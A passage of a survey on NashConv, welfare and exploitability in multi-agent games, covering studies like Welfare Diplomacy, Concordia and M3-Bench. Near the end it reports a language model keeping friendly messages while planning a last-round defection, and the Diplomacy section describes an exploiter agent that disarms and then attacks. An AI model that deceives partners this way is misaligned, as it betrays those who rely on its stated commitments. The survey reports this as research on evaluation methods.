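Smoothness bounds the worst total welfare at a given NashConv. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies the best total through the "exploitability welfare frontier", which is the highest social welfare that players can reach if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. The frontier limits the largest deviation gain, whereas NashConv sums the gains. It also lets players coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin flip that they all see, but each player must decide whether to deviate before seeing the signal.

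In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Three kinds of joint play determine the frontier.

| Joint play | Largest deviation gain | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 |
| A fair coin decides which player cooperates and which defects | 0.1 | 1.0 |
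| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The frontier consists of straight lines between these points. Raising the permitted gain $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.6 to the best total, while raising it by another 0.3 adds only 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove that in every game, as in this example, the frontier never falls and each increase in $\varepsilon$ adds at most as much welfare as an equal increase before it. They also prove that the frontier can be arbitrarily steep. A tiny $\varepsilon$ can therefore make a large difference to welfare, as it does for tit-for-tat players in a long game.

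The frontier gives the best possible total, but learning agents may end up well below it. Liu and colleagues ran four standard learning methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four ended in mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, the highest total is available with no exploitability, but all four reached the worse equilibrium.

The researchers propose another objective, which takes into account what groups of players could gain by switching together. For each group, they calculate the average gain per member from the group's best joint switch. Their method then looks for the joint play that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible. For the group of all $n$ players, the average gain is

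$$\frac{\text{OPT} - W(\pi)}{n},$$

which is the welfare that each player loses on average because the group doesn't reach its best outcome. NashConv omits this quantity.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could gain 0.4 by switching together from defection to cooperation. When both cooperate, either could gain 0.4 by defecting alone. The new method chooses the coin, which reduces both kinds of average gain to 0.1. In the Stag Hunt, it finds the better equilibrium.

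But this doesn't produce dependable cooperators. After the coin has landed, the player who is supposed to cooperate will earn 0 by doing so and could get 0.2 by defecting. Both players also have to accept the same coin. The method is efficient in games where few players affect each other, but finding the highest welfare even at zero exploitability is computationally hard in several common classes of games with many players.

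### Measuring NashConv and welfare together

The two measures had already diverged in earlier experiments on somewhat larger games. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a learning method with a controller that adjusts the method's settings to improve whatever measure the researchers choose. In three games, the researchers compared runs tuned for high social welfare with runs tuned for low NashConv.

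In Bargaining and TradeComm, runs designed for high welfare still reached an approximate Nash equilibrium, though more slowly than runs designed to find one. In TradeComm, two players exchange messages and then request trades, and both get 1 if their requests match and 0 otherwise. Because the players always receive the same payoff, their best outcome must be an equilibrium.

In Battleship, the runs that aimed for high welfare achieved it, but NashConv didn't converge to zero, probably because of the payoffs. In the general-sum version, sinking a ship earns the attacker the ship's value but costs the owner more, so the players' total payoff is highest if neither hits anything. But if one player holds back, the other gains by firing accurately, much like a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Li and colleagues used small versions of these games and three random seeds.

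In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) tracked both measures in twelve small games. They used the algorithm from Lanctot's 2017 paper and compared 16 rules for choosing the mixture of earlier policies that each new policy trains against.

NashConv and welfare diverged most clearly in Sheriff, a game where a smuggler tries to bribe an inspector. Two rules based on learning dynamics reduced NashConv the most, but rules that aimed for high welfare or a good bargain for both sides achieved significantly higher welfare than most others. In Tiny Bridge, a small cooperative card game, the same two learning rules were among the closest to the best total payoff. A rule's performance on NashConv was therefore a poor guide to its welfare in Sheriff and a better one in Tiny Bridge.

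Sheriff also shows that social welfare includes only the players' payoffs. Fines and bribes move money between the smuggler and the inspector, so their combined payoff is highest when the inspector lets a full load of illegal goods through. Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game, such as the customers of Radner's firms.

Even the welfare of an exact equilibrium can depend on how researchers looked for it. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) used several methods to build sets of negotiation policies, then computed a Nash equilibrium within each set. Two players had to divide three kinds of items, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. Averaged over five runs, the equilibria from their own method had higher welfare than those from the other methods. Each equilibrium had a NashConv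 of zero within its own set of policies, though a player might have gained by using a policy outside that set.

Li, Lanctot and colleagues also tested five agents with people in a similar game, Deal or No Deal. The players divide five to seven items, and each player's values for the full set add up to 10. Neither knows the other's values, and if they fail to agree within ten turns, both get nothing. One agent had learned by self-play, two were competitive, one was cooperative, and one aimed for a fair division.

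The game is too large to compute NashConv exactly, but the researchers published what each agent earned with every other agent. These payoffs are enough to calculate how much a player could gain by switching to another of the five agents. The table gives the resulting NashConv for each agent paired with a copy of itself. The last column gives the average of the agent's and the person's payoffs in games with people.

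| Agent | Payoff with a copy | NashConv among the five agents | Average payoff with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 1.56 | 6.18 |
| Competitive, first | 4.97 | 0.66 | 5.30 |
| Competitive, second | 5.04 | 0 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.67 | 1.04 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 6.52 | 0.88 | 6.69 |

Two copies of the second competitive agent have the lowest NashConv. Two copies of the cooperative agent earn about a third more, but either could gain 0.52 by switching to the first competitive agent. A lower NashConv doesn't always come with a lower payoff, since the self-play agent has both the lowest payoff with a copy of itself and the highest NashConv. Pairing the self-play agent with the cooperative agent gives a NashConv of only 0.14. Their total payoff of 12.68 is close to the cooperative pair's 13.34, but the self-play agent gets 7.05 and the cooperative agent 5.63.

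These NashConv values are rough lower bounds, because a player could have many better options than switching to one of the other four agents. The value of zero is also uncertain, because against the second competitive agent, a copy of it earns 5.04 and the self-play agent earns 5.02, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers' selection of agents provides further evidence. They put 113 agents into one large game, computed an equilibrium, and ranked the agents by how well each did against it. The self-play agent and the two competitive ones ranked at or near the top, but they had the lowest joint payoffs of the five, both with copies of themselves and with people. Pairs of people averaged 6.93 each, and only the fair agent came close to that level when paired with a person, with 7.39 for the person and 5.98 for itself.

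## What NashConv does establish, and which measures answer the other questions

NashConv is the right measure of whether a profile is self-enforcing, meaning that no player can gain by abandoning it alone. This matters wherever nobody can enforce an agreement, as in an arms treaty between rival states. The players' separate deviation gains can also be used to set penalties large enough to deter each player from deviating. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 1 by leaving mutual cooperation, so any fine above 1 for defecting makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

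A high NashConv can indicate that a convention depends on the players' restraint. If two players cooperate unconditionally, their NashConv is high because either could gain a lot by defecting, even if they have cooperated for 100 rounds and look like reliable partners.

NashConv sums the players' possible gains from deviating, so it doesn't show which player has a reason to break the convention. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, except that one plans to defect in the last round. That player averages 3.01 per round, the most it can get against this partner. Its partner could gain 0.02 per round by defecting in the last two rounds. If both players instead follow ordinary tit-for-tat, each could gain 0.01 per round. NashConv is 0.02 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires each player's separate gain.

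### Tracking an algorithm

Researchers also need NashConv, or a similar measure, to find out whether an algorithm is approaching an equilibrium. Checking a profile is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because each player's best response is an ordinary optimisation problem once the other players' policies are fixed. The check works no matter how the profile was found.

Ganzfried ran three algorithms for 20,000 steps each on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, tracking the largest gain any player could get by deviating and the sum of all players' gains. Counterfactual regret minimisation, on which CFR+ builds, did extremely well for the first several hundred steps and then got significantly worse. Fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of their partners' past play, improved quickly but fluctuated. Ganzfried's own method, which directly reduces the sum, improved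 slowly with almost no setbacks.

Ganzfried needed these measurements to know which profiles were worth keeping. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 steps, keeping the best profile from those steps, and refining it with the third method. This brought both the largest gain and the sum of the gains well below 0.0001.

### Reading a reported value

A NashConv value means little without the range of payoffs, and the players' payoffs should be in the same unit. If one player's payoffs are in cents and the other's in dollars, the first player's gains dominate the sum, even though the choice of units doesn't change the equilibria, as Gemp and colleagues note.

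The reported number also depends on how a paper combines the players' gains. Suppose each of ten players could gain 0.01 in one profile, while in another profile one player could gain 0.1 and the others nothing. Both profiles have a NashConv of 0.1 and an average gain of 0.01, but the largest gain is ten times higher in the second. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum in their two-player games, so an exploitability of 0.1 in their results is a NashConv of 0.2.

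In repeated games, readers also need to know whether payoffs are totals or averages. A NashConv of 2 could come from two tit-for-tat players if payoffs are totaled over all rounds, or from two unconditional cooperators if they are averaged per round.

### When a search has to find the best response

Researchers can compute exact best responses for some large games. The five zero-sum games that Rudolph and colleagues study include versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The largest has 29 billion states, and the calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. In larger games, researchers have to search for a best response and may miss the best deviation.

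In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a limited search for deviations can greatly underestimate NashConv. For two unconditional cooperators, a search that considers only policies that defect once finds a gain of 0.01 per round for each player. The estimated NashConv is then 0.02 instead of 2, and the pair appears as stable as two tit-for-tat players. For two players who defect first and then copy each other, the true value is 3.96. The best deviation starts by cooperating, which lowers the deviator's payoff by 1 in the first round, so a search that looks only one round ahead finds no gain and gives an estimate of 0.

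Finding a profitable deviation proves that a profile isn't an equilibrium, but failing to find one proves little unless the search was thorough. A good paper therefore describes how the search worked and how long it ran.

Sampling can cause the opposite error. If researchers estimate the payoffs of many candidate deviations from a few games each and report the highest, they tend to pick one whose estimate was inflated by luck. Testing the chosen deviation in new games corrects this. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared learning algorithms. They tried 50 settings per algorithm and game with three random seeds, then reran the best five with ten new seeds.

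They also warn against drawing conclusions from small games such as Leduc poker. Doing well in such games requires very precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, while in a large game an agent has to play well in a vast number of situations it never met in training.

### Small gains and closeness to an equilibrium

A tiny NashConv, even if accurate, doesn't mean that the players behave almost as they would at an exact equilibrium. Deviation gains measure payoff, while closeness in strategy space depends on the probabilities with which players choose their actions. A profile close to an exact equilibrium has small gains relative to the payoff range, but a profile with small gains can be far from any equilibrium. In the first section's example, mutual cooperation had a NashConv of 0.02, although the only equilibrium was mutual defection.

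Gemp and colleagues describe measuring distance in strategy space, for example by adding up the probability that a player gives to actions that aren't best responses. In that Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's distance is 1, the maximum, because it never plays a best response, although it could gain only 0.01 by switching. But this is the distance to a best response against the current partners, and a player near one may still be far from any exact equilibrium.

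No fixed threshold for NashConv solves the problem, even if all payoffs are on the same scale. Suppose ten players form five pairs, and each pair plays Matching Pennies, so at the only equilibrium all ten choose heads or tails with equal probability. An eleventh player chooses Left or Right. Both choices pay the same, except that Right pays 1 more if all ten others choose heads. This happens once in 1,024 games on average, so the eleventh player always chooses Right at the only exact equilibrium. If it always chooses Left instead, NashConv is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With twenty other players in ten pairs, NashConv is less than one millionth.

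The players' payoffs can differ as well. Suppose one of the ten gets a bonus of 1 whenever the eleventh player chooses Right. The bonus changes nobody's deviation gain, because its recipient can't influence it. But when the eleventh player chooses Left, the recipient earns 1 less than at the exact equilibrium.

The computer scientists Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis constructed three-player games in which a profile has extremely small deviation gains but is far from every exact equilibrium. They also gave evidence that, in games with three or more players, finding a profile near an exact equilibrium is much harder than finding one with small gains.

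### Measures for the other questions

To assess worst-case safety, researchers can report an agent's guaranteed payoff next to the security value. If the guaranteed payoff is lower, a safer policy exists, as it does for a stag hunter. In a large game, finding the guaranteed payoff requires a search for the partner policy that hurts the agent most, and a weak search makes the agent look safer than it is. The guaranteed payoff also doesn't measure how the agent does with ordinary partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer who maximises it gets an agent that always defects.

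Cross-play tests how an agent does with unfamiliar partners. Publishing the payoffs of every pairing is best, because an average can hide one disastrous combination. The results also depend on which agents are in the pool. If unconditional cooperators meet only each other and tit-for-tat players, they earn 3 per round in every pairing, even though they would earn 0 against a constant defector.

To test an agent against adaptive attack, evaluators train an exploiter against it, and the result depends on the exploiter's objective. If the agent hunts stag, an exploiter that maximises its own payoff will also hunt stag and reveal no weakness, while one that minimises the agent's payoff will hunt hare and leave the agent with nothing. If the agent will keep learning after release, it should also keep learning during the test, because a partner may be able to steer what it learns. A failed attack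 may only mean that the exploiter was poorly trained.

We can test how an agent responds to pressure by having a partner commit first and tell the agent. In Chicken, swerving is the better response to a partner who has locked the steering wheel, but a partner who knows that the agent never yields may not lock it. A test that fixes the partner's commitments in advance misses this benefit of stubbornness.

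Measuring cooperation takes at least two numbers: social welfare when cooperation is possible, and the agent's payoff when its partner defects. A pair of tit-for-tat players earns the same payoffs as a pair of unconditional cooperators. But against a constant defector over 100 rounds, an unconditional cooperator averages 0 and the defector 4, while a tit-for-tat player averages 0.99 and the defector 1.03. A further test checks whether the agent starts cooperating again when its partner does. These tests don't measure effects on people outside the game or show whether an agent cooperates only because doing so raises its own payoff.

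The table compares four profiles in which both players use the same policy. The figures for the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma are per round.

| Game | Both players' policy | NashConv | Guaranteed payoff | Security value | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma | always defect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | tit-for-tat | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| | always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
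| One-shot Stag Hunt | hunt stag | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

NashConv does not measure safety, even though a lower NashConv goes with a higher guaranteed payoff in the three Prisoner's Dilemma rows. Two stag hunters have a NashConv of 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 0. Tit-for-tat has a guaranteed payoff 0.01 lower than constant defection and earns 2 more with a copy of itself. Many developers would accept that trade, but they would not choose tit-for-tat if they picked the policy with the lowest NashConv.

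### Welfare and exploitation in Diplomacy

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) measured cooperation separately from the gains from deviating. They changed the rules of Diplomacy so that countries benefit from peace. Supply centres are territories that support military units, and each year a country earns one point for every centre it controls beyond its number of units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points. Disarming raises a country's score but makes its territory easier to take.

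Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, disarmament can be self-enforcing if the others seize the centres of anyone who breaks the agreement. The earlier everyone disarms, the more they all earn. But disarming before the final year requires the others to rearm and coordinate their response if someone attacks. The one exception to the proof is disarming two years before the end, when an attacker can profit because the others don't have enough time to retaliate.

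On the full map, six language models from 2023 each played five games against copies of themselves. The games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The researchers measured welfare by the geometric mean of the seven countries' points per year, which is high only if every country does reasonably well. Dividing the centres as evenly as possible and disarming at the end of the first year gives a score of about 4.84, the upper limit. GPT-4 had the highest welfare of the six models, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play. Many of the others matched random play or did worse.

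*Welfare Diplomacy: Benchmarking Language Model Cooperation* defines exploitability as how much deviators can gain. For a single deviator, this is its own gain. For a pair, it is the smaller of their two gains. The paper estimates exploitability with an exploiter that starts by playing like the GPT-4 agents. The exploiter switches to a policy trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy once the other countries have at most ten units in total, or after three years. It goes back to disarming when it holds more than ten centres or two years remain.

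A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The peaceful agents failed to defend against plausible attacks, kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours, and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it started attacking. High welfare among copies of the same agent therefore didn't mean that the agents could protect their cooperation.

Two exploiters together conquered more of the map, but the exploitability score fell because they had to share the territory and the score counted only the less successful one. The other countries had less territory left, so a measure of their losses would probably have risen. A measure based on deviators' gains can therefore fall while the damage to everyone else increases.

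The estimates could be too low or too high. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but the trained policy worked much better, and a stronger exploiter might have gained still more. But they ran only one game for each choice of exploiting country or pair and reported the highest result, which tends to select lucky games. The models are also several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

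### Unfamiliar groups in the Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues report that 197 people took part in the Concordia contest, which tested agents with unfamiliar partners, and that 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, such as the agent's memory and how it prepared information for the model.

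The organisers wrote the other players to follow patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only if others did. Tests with copies of the submitted agent in the majority can show whether a cooperative group withstands a few uncooperative members. Tests with the agent in the minority can show whether it adapts to the group's norms. Some final scenarios tested whether agents noticed that the group offered no opportunity to cooperate.

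The final evaluation used 14 new scenarios, with scores rescaled from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. The average score was 0.426, although agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. When a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, the expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The top agents then played with each other to decide the winner.

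Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the agents may have overfitted to familiar situations and partners. The small model sometimes produced meaningless output, which lowers a score for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The contest didn't estimate how much agents could gain by deviating, so it can't establish whether the successful groups were self-enforcing. Fourteen scenarios are also a small sample of the situations and partners an agent might meet.

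### Behaviour and stated reasons in M3-Bench

A cooperation rate doesn't show why an agent cooperates. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents' actions, their written reasons and their messages to partners. Its 24 games range from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, in which players hide their roles. The researchers tested 11 language models with and without messages, and ran 50 episodes for each pairing of a model with an opponent. They also recruited 50 people to play all the games, and included fixed players that used tit-for-tat, always defected or moved at random.

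The table gives average scores out of 100 on the hardest of four levels, where players have private information.

| Player | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The two models with the best reasoning scores in the table communicated much worse than the others. Xie and colleagues also conclude that people were more consistent than the models across the three scores, especially on this level. The Kuhn poker results support that conclusion, with scores of 72, 70 and 68 for people and 90, 87 and 76 for GPT-5.1. The averages in the table don't support it, since people's scores are 7.2 points apart and GPT-5.1's are only 2.5 apart.

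Claude Opus 4.5 graded the reasoning and communication, although it was also one of the models being compared. Xie and colleagues found that its grades agreed well with those of three human experts, and that another model's grades led to the same main findings. The main results give one score per game instead of one per opponent, so they don't show how a model did against a constant defector.

In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1, both models knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. The average self-interest score of its stated reasons rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but its commitments became weaker.

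With a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that defects only in the last round has a lower deviation gain than one that cooperates to the end, so choosing the agent with the lower gain would select the defector. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decisions. In this game, however, the written reasons became more self-interested before the defection, while the first nine moves showed no sign of it.
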